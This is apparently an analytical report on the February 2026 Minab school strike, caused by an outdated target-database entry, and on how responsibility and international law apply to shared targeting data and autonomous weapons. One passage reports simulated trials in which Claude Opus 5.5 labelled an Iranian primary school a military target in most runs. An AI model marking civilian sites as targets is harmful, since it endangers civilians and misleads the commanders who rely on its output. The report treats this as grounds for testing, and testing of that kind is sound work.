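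## The Minab school strike and a stale record in a shared target database

A stored record can stay wrong for years, much longer than the wrong labels in the Red Sea shootings, which lasted for minutes. The clearest public example is an entry for the building that housed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. At least two missiles hit the school with children inside on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran.

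Counts of the dead range from 156 to 182. In April, the local prosecutor lowered the Iranian total from 168 to 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and an unborn child. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 people, all identified by name, including 123 children. The New York Times (2026) reported an early Iranian figure of at least 175. Cohen's July report for CNN, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, cites Iranian state media for 168 children and 14 adults. The two lower counts are more reliable because they are based on lists of names, and Airwars found independent sources for 152 of the people on the prosecutor's list.

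### How the entry stayed wrong

The building once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images examined by The New York Times show that a fence went up between it and the base sometime between 2013 and 2016. The nearby watchtowers disappeared, three public entrances opened, a sports field was painted on the asphalt, and the walls were painted blue and pink. These details are the best-supported part of the account because they don't depend on unnamed officials.

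The account of the database comes from people briefed on the military's preliminary findings. They told The New York Times that the entry came from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps the US armed forces develop targets. Its "target coding" still marked the building as military. Officers at CENTCOM, which ran the war, used that entry to create the coordinates for the strike. In *US may have struck Iranian girls' school after using outdated targeting data*, a Reuters report from the same day, Ali and Stewart (2026) cited two sources who also blamed out-of-date intelligence. The two outlets may have spoken to some of the same people, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks.

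According to the Los Angeles Times, as summarised by The Decoder, an analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not linked to the official database from which the military develops its targets, so the note never reached commanders. At least two intelligence databases have never been linked to that database. People reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its entry.

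The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the images used for the strike were seven years old. If so, they dated from about 2019, at least three years after the fence went up, and should have shown a building fenced off from the base. Their age alone therefore cannot explain the mistake. Either nobody examined them closely, or whoever did could not change the entry or did not try.

Senior commanders had a later chance to catch the error, but they bypassed warnings that intelligence about possible targets in Iran was severely out of date, CNN's sources said. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts were part of the software the Pentagon uses to develop targets. Two of the sources told Cohen that commanders went ahead for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war, and that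 this contributed directly to the strike. This account comes from a few anonymous people who spoke to one news organisation.

Several offices should have checked the entry. Intelligence officers are expected to update old DIA data with imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, and CENTCOM's officers are responsible for checking whatever another agency sends them. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the strike, notes that under US doctrine, targeting officers should review all sources of intelligence instead of accepting an inherited label. It also points out that a military lawyer who relied on the DIA's classification would not have found the error. The same is true of any other office that relied only on that entry.

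The United States had made a similar mistake in 1999, when an airstrike hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had given the military wrong targeting data, based partly on outdated maps, and planners had assumed that the agency had verified the site. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because his staff were "spread thin".

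### What the US government has confirmed

The US government has confirmed much less than the unnamed officials have. As of June, according to Airwars, it had said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the base, and had not admitted harming civilians. The physical evidence for US responsibility is stronger than these statements. The United States is the only country in the war known to use Tomahawk cruise missiles, and a video verified by The New York Times shows one hitting the base beside the school. CNN's sources said the military's own initial reviews pointed to US responsibility within a week.

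President Donald Trump has disputed this. On 7 March he said that the strike "was done by Iran", and two days later he said that he didn't know enough about it. When reporters asked in June whether he would hold anyone in his administration accountable, he replied, "Mistakes are made; war is nasty", according to an NBC News story in Reader Supported News' *Pentagon*. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that he also said in June that he had seen nothing to make him believe the United States had carried out the attack. In July he accepted that old intelligence or a US mistake was "possible", but suggested without evidence that images of American missile fragments at the site could be "AI generated".

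None of these statements addresses the database entry. The president's doubts are about who fired, and the published evidence on that is strong. It is less certain how the entry stayed in the database, because nearly everything known about that comes from anonymous sources.

### AI and the civilian-protection office

Early reports largely cleared AI of blame. In March, officials told The New York Times that the error was a human failure and that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. The newspaper reported that Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, works with the military's Maven Smart System and other software to identify points of interest, but does not directly create targets. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who also blamed people.

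That account changed in September. Torpey's *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation based on accounts from officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. The officials described a cascade of preventable failures, including overreliance on AI. Bloomberg reported in October that the review found flawed intelligence, out-of-date imagery and overreliance on AI, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026).

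Both accounts can be right. The label dates from when the building belonged to the base, so AI did not invent it. But officers may have trusted software to catch an old entry, or taken its output as a sign that someone had checked. Just Security suggests that a tool that used the DIA's labels without verifying them could have "laundered" the error by making it look like a confident analytical finding. The claim that people relied too much on AI is better supported than this hypothesis, but until the Pentagon publishes its review, outsiders cannot tell which checks people left to the software.

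In November, IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* (2026) reported on simulated trials by Vals, a company that tests AI models. In 69 to 72 per cent of the trials, Claude Opus 5.5 labelled a primary school in Iran as a military site to be attacked. These results are a reason to test such models before anyone uses them to check a target list, but they don't show what any software did in the February strike.

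Cuts to civilian-protection staff may have removed another check. The Trump administration scaled back a Pentagon office that Congress had created to prevent such accidents, according to OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026). Wes Bryant, who led the office's civilian-harm assessments, said staff knew the "no-strike list", a register of civilian sites in other countries, was out of date, and the office had discussed updating it. That work stopped after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office, the Daily Herald reported.

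The cuts are well documented, but their effect on this strike is uncertain. A current no-strike list would have helped only if it had included the school and someone had compared it with the target list. The cuts also cannot explain why the entry was wrong for so long, because Hegseth took office in 2025, about six years after the analyst's note and at least nine after the fence appeared.

### The unpublished investigation

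In March, CENTCOM's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, ordered an administrative investigation known as a 15-6. Three unnamed officials told Reuters that such an investigation can become the basis for disciplinary action (Al-Monitor, 2026). Members of Congress said a general from outside CENTCOM submitted a first version in April. On 19 May, Cooper said publicly that the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026).

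By July the military had still not ordered the third stage of its standard damage assessment, in which analysts, usually from the DIA, review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. CNN's sources called the omission unprecedented for a notable strike and said that CENTCOM had locked down the interviews with those involved, so officers planning further strikes on Iran could not learn from them. A US official told CNN that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage and had taken longer because the failures went back years and involved several layers of the military.

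A Senate draft of the annual defence bill would restrict three-quarters of Hegseth's travel budget until he hands over details of the strike, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senators Seek to Pressure Hegseth on Iran Girls' School Strike* (2026). Kaine (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Hegseth on 24 July to ask what formal procedure analysts have for reporting doubts about a target, and what review follows. These are the right questions about the 2019 note, because they concern the route a correction should have taken.

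In September, the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime, and judged that leaving the entry out of date amounted to more than negligence. The State Department rejected the mission's report as lacking credibility. In October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to keep the Pentagon's own report closed until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. A news search in December 2026 found no published Pentagon report and no announcement that the Pentagon had disciplined anyone.

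### Getting a correction to every copy

The analyst's note was in one system and the target entry in another. Engineers could connect them by giving each site a permanent number that every tool uses. If an analyst recorded a doubt under that number, the software would mark the site "disputed" in the target database until a named person resolved the doubt.

The mark should suspend the entry without deleting it, because an analyst can be wrong, and an enemy might plant a false report that a real base has become a school. If the mark deleted the entry, such a report would hide the base. With the entry suspended, the military only has to spend some time looking at the site again, and that delay matters little for a fixed target.

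Other systems may already have copied the old label into maps, plans and vehicle software, so correcting the official database is not enough. The database also has to record which systems copied the label, send each one the correction and collect receipts. Suppose the team on the farm road has stored the farmyard as a firing position. At noon an operator learns that the shot came from somewhere else and clears the entry. A and C confirm the change within seconds, but B has lost radio contact and does not regain it until three o'clock. The operator can tell from the missing receipt that B still has the old entry, but this does not stop B from acting on it during those three hours.

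### Expiry and re-verification

While B is out of contact, it has to rely on an expiry date. After that date, its software stops treating the farmyard as hostile unless someone has rechecked it.

The Minab alerts apparently warned users that entries needed fresh checks but left the old entries usable. Pearls and Irritations' *US strike on Iranian school came after ‘bypassed warnings’* quotes the message that the intelligence "needed to be re-vetted". With hundreds of entries flagged at once, a commander in a hurry can easily come to regard such a warning as routine. A block is stricter because it removes the site from the list of available targets until an analyst confirms it. Commanders may insist on a way round the block for emergencies, but the software can require a name and a reason for each exception, so that investigators can later see who made it and why.

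An entry's age should also be counted from the date of the newest evidence the reviewer examined. If it is counted from the latest review, repeated reviews can keep an entry current forever without any new evidence. Kaine's letter describes the school as having been repeatedly "revalidated" as a legitimate target. If entries expire after five years and a reviewer approves one in 2025 using images from 2019, counting from the review keeps it valid until 2030, although it would have expired in 2024 if counted from the images.

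Even that rule would not have caught the error in 2019 if the images from that year already showed a school and nobody noticed. A reviewer who sees the word "military" before opening an image may look for a base and think they see one, much as people in the experiments deferred to a machine's answer. One remedy is for reviewers to describe the site before seeing its label. If a description such as "walled yard, sports field, three street entrances" conflicted with the label "naval facility", the software could send the entry to a second analyst.

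Sensible time limits for records depend on the site. A runway is likely to remain a runway for decades, while a barracks on the edge of a town can become a clinic within months. Buildings next to a boundary need particular care, since an army can give up one corner of a base and keep the rest. The wider list may hold many records of sites that have since changed. According to The Decoder, some of the target data that the US military used in Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old. Even at the low rate of change assumed in the earlier ageing example, a large share of entries would be wrong after that long.

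The main argument against strict expiry is that checking entries takes staff time. As an invented example, suppose 3,000 entries have expired and each takes 20 minutes to check. That is 1,000 hours of work, or two and a half eight-hour days for 50 analysts, though difficult sites would take much longer. But buildings don't move, and a country that plans to open a war with strikes on fixed sites can start checking weeks in advance. If time runs short, it can postpone strikes on the unchecked sites.

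### How the case differs from a team of autonomous vehicles

People chose the Minab target, and they had far more time to do it than a vehicle that has just come under fire. Former military leaders told Semafor that the base would have been a "deliberate target", one that planners select in advance from intelligence and satellite images. It was probably on a list that the United States has compiled over decades and that military lawyers scrutinise. People would also have reviewed the targets in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. These steps are normal practice, but it is not yet public how closely CENTCOM followed them that week.

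The strike therefore provides no error rate for autonomous identification, but it is relevant to the stored records that a vehicle team might load before a mission. A vehicle that receives a list of hostile sites cannot consult the analyst who doubted one of them, and it may have only seconds to act. Its cameras can, however, record the current state of the site. A drone above the school could have recorded children in the yard, but this would have helped only if its software gave the current view more weight than the old label or sent the conflict to a person with the authority to stop the attack.

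## Who answers for a shared mistake

Suppose the armies of two allied states write to a shared recognition database. Vehicle A, from the first state, photographs a civilian truck loaded with irrigation pipes, and its software labels the truck a hostile rocket launcher. A's operator accepts the label without enlarging the picture. The database stores the label but not the picture. Six hours later, vehicle B, from the second state, finds the truck parked at a filling station. B's commander reads the stored label and approves an attack that kills the driver and a passenger.

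A state that breaks international law owes compensation. A criminal court punishes individuals and needs proof of what each of them knew or intended. In this case the states are much more likely than any individual to be legally responsible for the deaths.

### When a truck is a lawful target

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, forbids attacks on civilians and civilian objects, a rule called distinction. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, allows an attack on an object only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage at the time. A tank is a military objective by nature. A truck usually becomes one through use, for example when soldiers load it with rockets, and can become civilian again when they unload it.

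A label that is correct when assigned could be wrong six hours later. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) raised this problem in UN talks on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while, then returns to purely civilian use before the strike.

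If there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, the protocol requires the attacker to treat them as one. It applies a similar presumption to objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as schools and houses, and an ordinary truck probably qualifies too. The protocol sets no numerical threshold for doubt. When Britain ratified it, Britain declared that the presumption for people applies only when substantial doubt remains after a commander has assessed the available information, and that the presumption does not override the duty to protect one's own troops.

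The United States has not ratified the protocol, but under a 2023 revision of the Pentagon's Law of War Manual, commanders are to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. A "hostile" label in a database is available information, so the presumption helps the truck driver only if commanders know how far to trust the label.

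The protocol also requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target. States generally take "feasible" to mean practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones. The truck was parked and threatened nobody, so B's commander could have moved a camera closer or asked A's operator for the picture. If the truck had been driving fast towards B's soldiers, the commander might not have had time to do either.

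Lawyers judge a commander's decision on the information reasonably available at the time. This is harder when a database overstates how certain an identification is. In the earlier example, copies of one report raised the displayed chance that an object was hostile from 15 to 98 per cent. No reasonable commander would attack a parked truck at 15 per cent. But a commander who saw 98 per cent and could not have known about the copies might have acted reasonably, in which case the fault would lie with whoever designed or approved the display. B's commander would have much less of an excuse if a source tag had revealed the copying.

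### How far each state is responsible

The UN's International Law Commission set out the general rules in 2001. A state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations, and the conduct of its armed forces is attributable to it. B's state therefore can't escape responsibility just by blaming its ally's label. If B's commander skipped a feasible check, B's state broke its own duty to verify the target and owes compensation.

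Lawyers disagree about whether the state is responsible if the commander did everything feasible. Many hold that a reasonable mistake does not breach the ban on attacking civilians. Others argue that the state should pay because it attacked a civilian truck, whatever its forces believed. Governments can avoid the question by paying without admitting liability, as the United States did in 1996 when it agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of those killed on Iran Air Flight 655.

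A's state supplied the label, and a state is responsible for aiding another state's wrongful act if it knows the circumstances of that act. A's state believed the truck was a rocket launcher, so it probably lacked this knowledge. That would change if A's operator enlarged the picture at noon, recognised the pipes and sent no correction, and A's state also knew that B was likely to attack. Lawyers still dispute whether the assisting state must intend to help with the wrongful act or only know about it.

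A's state may also have broken its own duty to take precautions, which covers people who plan or decide on an attack. A's operator arguably took part in planning the attack if the allies agreed to use the label "hostile" to propose targets, but that argument is weak if they agreed to use it only to warn other vehicles to keep away.

A peacetime case shows how a state can be at fault for the information it passes on. In 1988, British soldiers in Gibraltar shot dead three members of the Irish Republican Army. Officials had told the soldiers, as if it were certain, that the suspects could set off a car bomb by remote control, but the suspects had no detonator with them. In *McCann v United Kingdom* (1995), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the soldiers honestly believed what they had been told. By ten votes to nine, it still found that Britain had violated the right to life, partly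 because the authorities did not allow enough for errors in their intelligence. A database that displays a suspicion as a fact creates the same danger, although the case involved one state and human rights law, so it does not decide how wartime allies share responsibility.

Both states could be responsible for the same two deaths, although the victims' families could not recover the full loss twice. Bringing a claim would be difficult because courts in one country usually cannot hear a claim against another state over its military operations, and the International Court of Justice hears cases only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction. Yugoslavia sued ten NATO members there over the 1999 bombing campaign, but the court dismissed the cases for lack of jurisdiction without deciding who was responsible.

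### Why B's commander would probably not face a war crimes charge

Carelessness that makes a state liable is seldom enough to convict its commander of a war crime. The statute of the International Criminal Court covers *intentionally* directing an attack against civilians or civilian objects. A mistake of fact is a defence if it means the accused lacked the required intent, and B's commander intended to destroy a rocket launcher.

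The defence is weaker for a commander who suspects the truck is civilian and refuses to look. In 2003, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić over attacks on civilians in Sarajevo, and held that recklessness could satisfy the mental element of the crime. Recklessness may not be enough at the International Criminal Court.

The US attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015 shows what tends to happen instead. The aircraft's crew had coordinates that led to an empty field, and they then picked out the hospital because it roughly matched a description, relayed from Afghan allies, of a Taliban-held building. The attack killed 42 people. The US military disciplined 16 personnel but brought no criminal charges, and General Joseph Votel, then head of US Central Command, said that an unintentional attack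 was not a war crime.

Command responsibility would not make B's commander criminally liable here. Under this doctrine, military commanders are criminally responsible if they knew or should have known about their subordinates' crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. The doctrine applies only if a subordinate has committed a crime, so a commander's carelessness is not enough by itself. Software cannot commit a crime, and A's operator did not commit one by making an honest mistake. The operator also served another state and was not under the authority of B's commander. National military law is more likely to apply, since many armed forces can punish neglect of duty without proof that anyone meant to harm civilians.

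### A's operator, the database's keeper and the developer

An honest but careless operator would probably face retraining, removal from the post or discipline, which only A's state could impose. But an operator who recognised the pipes and deliberately entered "hostile" to have the driver killed could be guilty of murder as a war crime, even if B's commander had committed no crime. The International Criminal Court's statute covers a person who commits a crime through someone else, even if that other person is innocent.

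The database's keeper may never choose a target, but can still prevent an attack by making old records expire and forwarding corrections. If A's operator did send a correction at noon and the keeper left it in a queue, the keeper's failure would be a more direct cause of the deaths than the operator's, but it still would not be a war crime without the required intent. In Minab, too, the correction failed to reach the official target database.

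Responsibility also depends on whom the keeper works for. If A's state lends B's state an analyst who works under the authority of B's state, the law generally attributes the analyst's conduct to B's state. In a joint headquarters staffed by both armies, each state could argue that the analyst was acting for the other, unless the allies settled the point in advance.

The developer is the hardest party to hold responsible. The International Criminal Court tries people, not companies, and a programmer who sold imperfect software did not intend an attack on a civilian truck. Civil claims face other obstacles. Families of people killed on Flight 655 sued the US government and companies involved in building the cruiser's Aegis combat system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a US appeals court rejected the claims because US law bars suits against the government over wartime combat, and the court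 extended that protection to the companies.

An army can still penalise a supplier under its contract if the software performs worse than promised, but only if the contract sets an error rate for civilian trucks like this one. If it sets only an overall detection rate, the buyer has no basis for complaining about a truck wrongly identified as hostile.

### The responsibility gap

In the truck case, a person approved the attack. The philosopher Robert Sparrow considered what happens when no person does. His article *Killer Robots* (2007) argues that using fully autonomous weapons would be wrong because nobody could fairly answer for the deaths they caused. The argument has five steps:

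1. A war can be fought justly only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it.
2. The designers are not responsible if they warned buyers about the weapon's limits, or if the weapon acts in ways that they could not predict or control.
3. The commander is not responsible if the weapon chooses its own targets, because the commander's orders do not determine which ones it chooses.
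4. The machine is not responsible, because nobody can meaningfully punish it.
5. There is no other suitable candidate, so it would be wrong to use such weapons.

The usual reply to the third step is that people chose to deploy the weapon. If B's commander had ordered B to attack any vehicle that the database labels hostile, B would have selected the truck, but the commander would have knowingly accepted the risk of wrong labels. Commanders accept a similar risk with artillery shells that may land off target. Sparrow anticipated this reply and thought it treated an autonomous weapon like any other weapon. He thought that holding the commander responsible became less fair the more the machine decided for itself.

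The comparison with artillery seems sound for today's recognition software. Engineers can measure how often software mistakes pipes for rocket tubes, much as they can measure how far shells scatter. If nobody has measured the error rate, the commander cannot know the risk, but someone can still answer for the decision to deploy the weapon anyway. Sparrow's argument is stronger against a system that keeps learning after deployment, because last month's tests may not describe its behaviour today.

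Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller challenge the first step in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016). Engineers work to standards that limit how often a bridge or aircraft may fail, and they are not necessarily to blame for a failure within the permitted rate. Simpson and Müller argue that authorities could set such a rate for weapons. Responsibility would then fall on officials who set it too high, makers whose weapons exceeded it, or commanders who used the weapon outside its limits. One difficulty is that people who cross a bridge benefit from it, while the truck driver gained nothing from B and had no say in the rate.

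Another reply is that the state remains liable even if no individual is to blame. State compensation can pay for a funeral and support a family, but Sparrow's first step requires identifying a person who did wrong. State liability also depends on a breach of the law, and a reasonable mistake may not be one. In 2016, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed closing that gap with "war torts", which would make states pay for serious harm from autonomous weapons without proof that anyone was at fault.

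Sparrow's first step is probably too strong. Human soldiers also kill civilians through honest mistakes for which nobody deserves punishment, and few people think this alone makes a war unjust. The truck case raises a more ordinary problem, since several people did something wrong but none did enough to be convicted.

### Many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson, writing about government officials in 1980, called this the problem of many hands. A's operator could say that B's commander should have checked, B's commander could say that the label came from a trusted ally, and the keeper could say that nobody had reported an error. The developer could point to the manual's warning about long objects on trucks, and all of these statements might be true.

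In a 2022 analysis, Vincent Boulanin of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute gave four reasons why accountability is unusually difficult with autonomous weapons. How the law applies to them is unsettled; unpredictable software makes old disputes about blame worse; many people are involved, from programmers to commanders; and a commander may be unable to foresee what the system will do. Burak Oktenli, who summarises the analysis in the Lieber Institute's *Whose Decision Was It?* (2026), considers only the last of these to be partly an engineering problem.

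In the truck case, better engineering could also help investigators establish which of the people involved did what. Every record could name the person who accepted it, the person responsible for reviewing it and the systems that copied it. But a court still could not add four minor failures together to convict one person of a serious crime.

State responsibility is better suited to mistakes involving several people, as long as they all act for the same state. If the operator, the keeper and the commander all served in the same army, their state would be responsible for the conduct of all three and would gain nothing if they blamed one another. In a coalition, however, the state that shared the record can say that it only supplied information, and the state that used the record can say that it reasonably relied on it. Allies could prevent this by agreeing beforehand which of them will compensate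 victims when a shared record is wrong, and dividing the cost among themselves afterwards.

### Decision rules and weapons reviews

Oktenli argues that responsibility depends on the decision rule that engineers and commanders choose long before an attack. That rule also determines where human judgment enters. He describes three patterns. In one, a group of drones attacks only if each drone's own threshold is met. In another, the operation succeeds if enough drones reach their targets, so no single drone's conduct shows whether the attack was lawful. In the third, the other drones follow a leader, so it is easy to tell where the decision was made, but any error by the leader passes to every follower.

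Oktenli concludes that the decision rule belongs in the weapons review. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine whether a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. He writes that the reviewer should be able to identify where a human makes a judgment in each mode of operation before a swarm flies.

The earlier comparison of "any", "majority" and "all" supports his conclusion because the same three sensors gave very different results depending on the rule. A reviewer who examined only the sensors and the warhead would miss this difference.

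Design does not completely fix the place of human judgment. Many systems have settings, and an operator may be able to change "all" to "any" from a menu during a mission. A commander can also add a check that the software does not require, for example by ordering B's crew to look at every truck before they fire. A review therefore has to cover which settings users can change and who has permission to change them.

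People may also exercise little judgment at a human step in the design, as when the US Navy's sonar operators accepted many of the software's wrong cues. Oktenli's first pattern treats the drones' individual thresholds as a chain of human confirmations, but if software applies the thresholds, five drones can agree without any person having judged the target.

When A and B belong to different states in a coalition, each state reviews its own system, and the combination that attacked the truck may go unreviewed. Armies also rarely publish their reviews, so allies might have to exchange them confidentially. B's reviewers would need to know A's error rates, the age of the records and whether B's display can distinguish copies from separate observations.

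### What an audit log can prove

Oktenli also wants every autonomous weapon to keep a log that nobody can secretly alter. One common method is to compute a short digital fingerprint of each entry and include it in the next entry. If someone changes A's label from "hostile" to "unknown", the fingerprint no longer matches, and neither do the ones that follow. An intruder could still rewrite the whole chain unless copies of the latest fingerprint are kept elsewhere.

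Such a log can show when the sensors disagreed, what probability the software assigned and whether its classification kept changing. But Oktenli points out that the log alone cannot show whether the inputs were true. An adversary who slowly distorts what a swarm observes can leave an orderly log full of false information. The log has the same limitation after an honest mistake, since A's log would correctly record that the software classified the pipes as rocket tubes but would not show that the classification was wrong.

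How serious this limit is depends on what the log stores. Investigators could not test the label if A kept nothing else. With the picture as well, they could enlarge it and find the pipes. They could also compare it with pictures from other vehicles, which would expose many honest mistakes and some deceptions. Only evidence from outside the network, such as an inspection on the ground, would reveal a good decoy.

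Pictures take far more memory and radio capacity than labels, and a vehicle may be destroyed with its log on board. An ally may also refuse to release pictures that reveal how good its cameras are. B's state might then have a perfect log of its own attack but be unable to check the label it began with. Requiring the state that supplied the label to preserve the original evidence for a fixed period, and to give it to a joint investigation, would help more than making B's log harder to alter.

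### US Directive 3000.09

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each attack. Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, with exceptions for some defensive systems.

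Semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, generally do not need this senior review. If B were American, it would probably count as semi-autonomous in the truck case, because its commander selected the truck. The directive would then leave checking the quality of A's label to ordinary testing, legal review and the commander's judgment.

If machine learning changes how a system operates, the 2023 text requires the system to be tested again to confirm that it is still safe and works as intended. A model update from a shared pool would therefore call for new tests. It is less clear that a new database record would, because the record can change which truck B attacks without changing B's software.

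President Trump ordered the Pentagon in June to update the directive within 90 days, according to a Washington Post report relayed by Yu (2026) in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*. The Pentagon had not released the new policy by late September, so the 2023 version remained the public text. It is not yet known whether the update will keep the requirements on human judgment and retesting.

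### What the draft international rules cover

From 2024 to 2026, a group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) worked on elements of a possible international agreement under the CCW. The group adopted a final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The report defines such a weapon as a combination of weapons and technological components that together can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, without intervention by a human operator.

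Whether B falls under this definition depends on its orders. According to an automatic United Nations transcript of the final session, the chair distinguished between a particular group of targets chosen by people, such as one enemy formation, and a category within which the weapon chooses. An order to attack any vehicle labeled hostile in the database would leave the choice to B, so B would be covered. The chair added that a system's capabilities matter, not the purpose its designers built it for.

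The definition could also cover A and the database. Earlier drafts included only "functionally integrated" components, as Aurel Sari explains in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). That wording would have excluded a weather station that sends data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without it. The adopted phrase, "operating together", is looser. The chair said the meaning had not really changed, but Sari doubts this. On a literal reading, a sensor might count as part of a weapon, and need an Article 36 review, merely because it can contribute to targeting. Sari finds it unclear whether states intended this.

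That reading would extend the review of B to A's camera and the shared records, which the truck case suggests would be useful. But it would be hard to apply, because the combination of sensors changes from one mission to the next, and an army could hardly repeat a full legal review whenever an ally's drone joined the network. The army could instead review the conditions for joining, such as source tags, expiry dates and tested error rates.

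The draft rules cover machine learning in more detail than data sharing. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft, would have states ensure that a weapon cannot significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". It also calls for a new review if a modification has a significant impact on how the weapon identifies, selects or engages targets. Training a model on A's mislabelled pictures could meet that test, but if the update affects only one type of truck, it is debatable whether the impact is "significant".

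The December draft would have states reduce bias in data sets and automation bias, provide understandable displays and investigate incidents. These measures are all relevant to the truck case, but the draft has no rule on data that one system receives from another. It does not require shared records to carry a source or an expiry date, or allies to forward corrections. The chair's summary of the adopted report, in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, mentions no such rule either.

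Delegates came closest to the subject when they discussed whether a weapon's outputs should be "traceable". In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the September debate, the British delegate explained that the term usually refers to reconstructing a system's life cycle, the history of its data and the logic behind its outputs. Investigators would need such a reconstruction to follow the label from B back to A. Britain did not object to the idea but suggested that the text refer only to explainability.

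Some safeguards were dropped in the final negotiations. Yu reports that, according to the Washington Post's anonymous sources, US and Russian diplomats led a rewrite in the last 15 hours. It removed requirements that weapons be "predictable and reliable" and that humans review attacks on AI-selected targets beforehand. The US and Russian foreign ministries did not respond to the newspaper's questions. Austria separately told the September preparatory meeting that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute, and that important paragraphs had been removed.

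### States for and against a treaty

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what to do with the experts' text. According to Løvold's *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026), Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to negotiate a new protocol in 25 days of talks during 2027. Under a Peruvian compromise proposal, described in Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026), there would be 30 days of talks over two years and a draft protocol by 2028.

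The conference agreed to neither. It gave the experts until 2028 to draft an "instrument" and postponed deciding whether to make it legally binding, according to JURIST. The convention's 128 member states decide by consensus, so opposition from the United States, Russia and others blocked a treaty mandate. Switzerland, which presided over the conference, called the result a significant step forward.

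The United States favoured voluntary norms. Russia's delegate told the preparatory meeting that existing law fully applies to these weapons and that there was no convincing case for further restrictions. He said that states should choose their own forms of human control and that autonomous weapons could reduce harm. Türkiye joined the consensus on the experts' text on the understanding that it creates no new obligations, and opposed using it as a step towards a binding treaty. China welcomed the text and called for a mandate acceptable to everyone. Britain also prioritised broad support.

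The truck case partly supports these opponents. Existing law already forbids an attack on a civilian truck and requires B's commander to verify the target, and a treaty that repeated those duties would not have saved the driver. Supporters reply that current law was not designed for automated targeting. Austria argued that another round of discussion without a mandate to negotiate would not settle the remaining disputes. Existing law also leaves states to decide how to check, date and withdraw a label, and most of the failures in the truck case occurred in those steps.

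Many states support a treaty, but the exact number is hard to determine. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted the states ready in September to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. In November, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reported a higher number, which according to JURIST includes states that are merely open to negotiating. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged the September text incomplete but sufficient to start negotiations.

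The ICRC also wants a binding treaty, with two rules that the experts' text lacks. One would ban autonomous weapons that target people. The other would limit autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars, because these are much less likely than a truck or a bus to have become civilian by the time of the strike. Under the second rule, B could not lawfully have used a stored label of past rocket-carrying as grounds to attack a truck on its own. The rule could still fail to prevent an attack if the truck was falsely labelled "tank" or "rocket launcher", or if a commander selected it personally.
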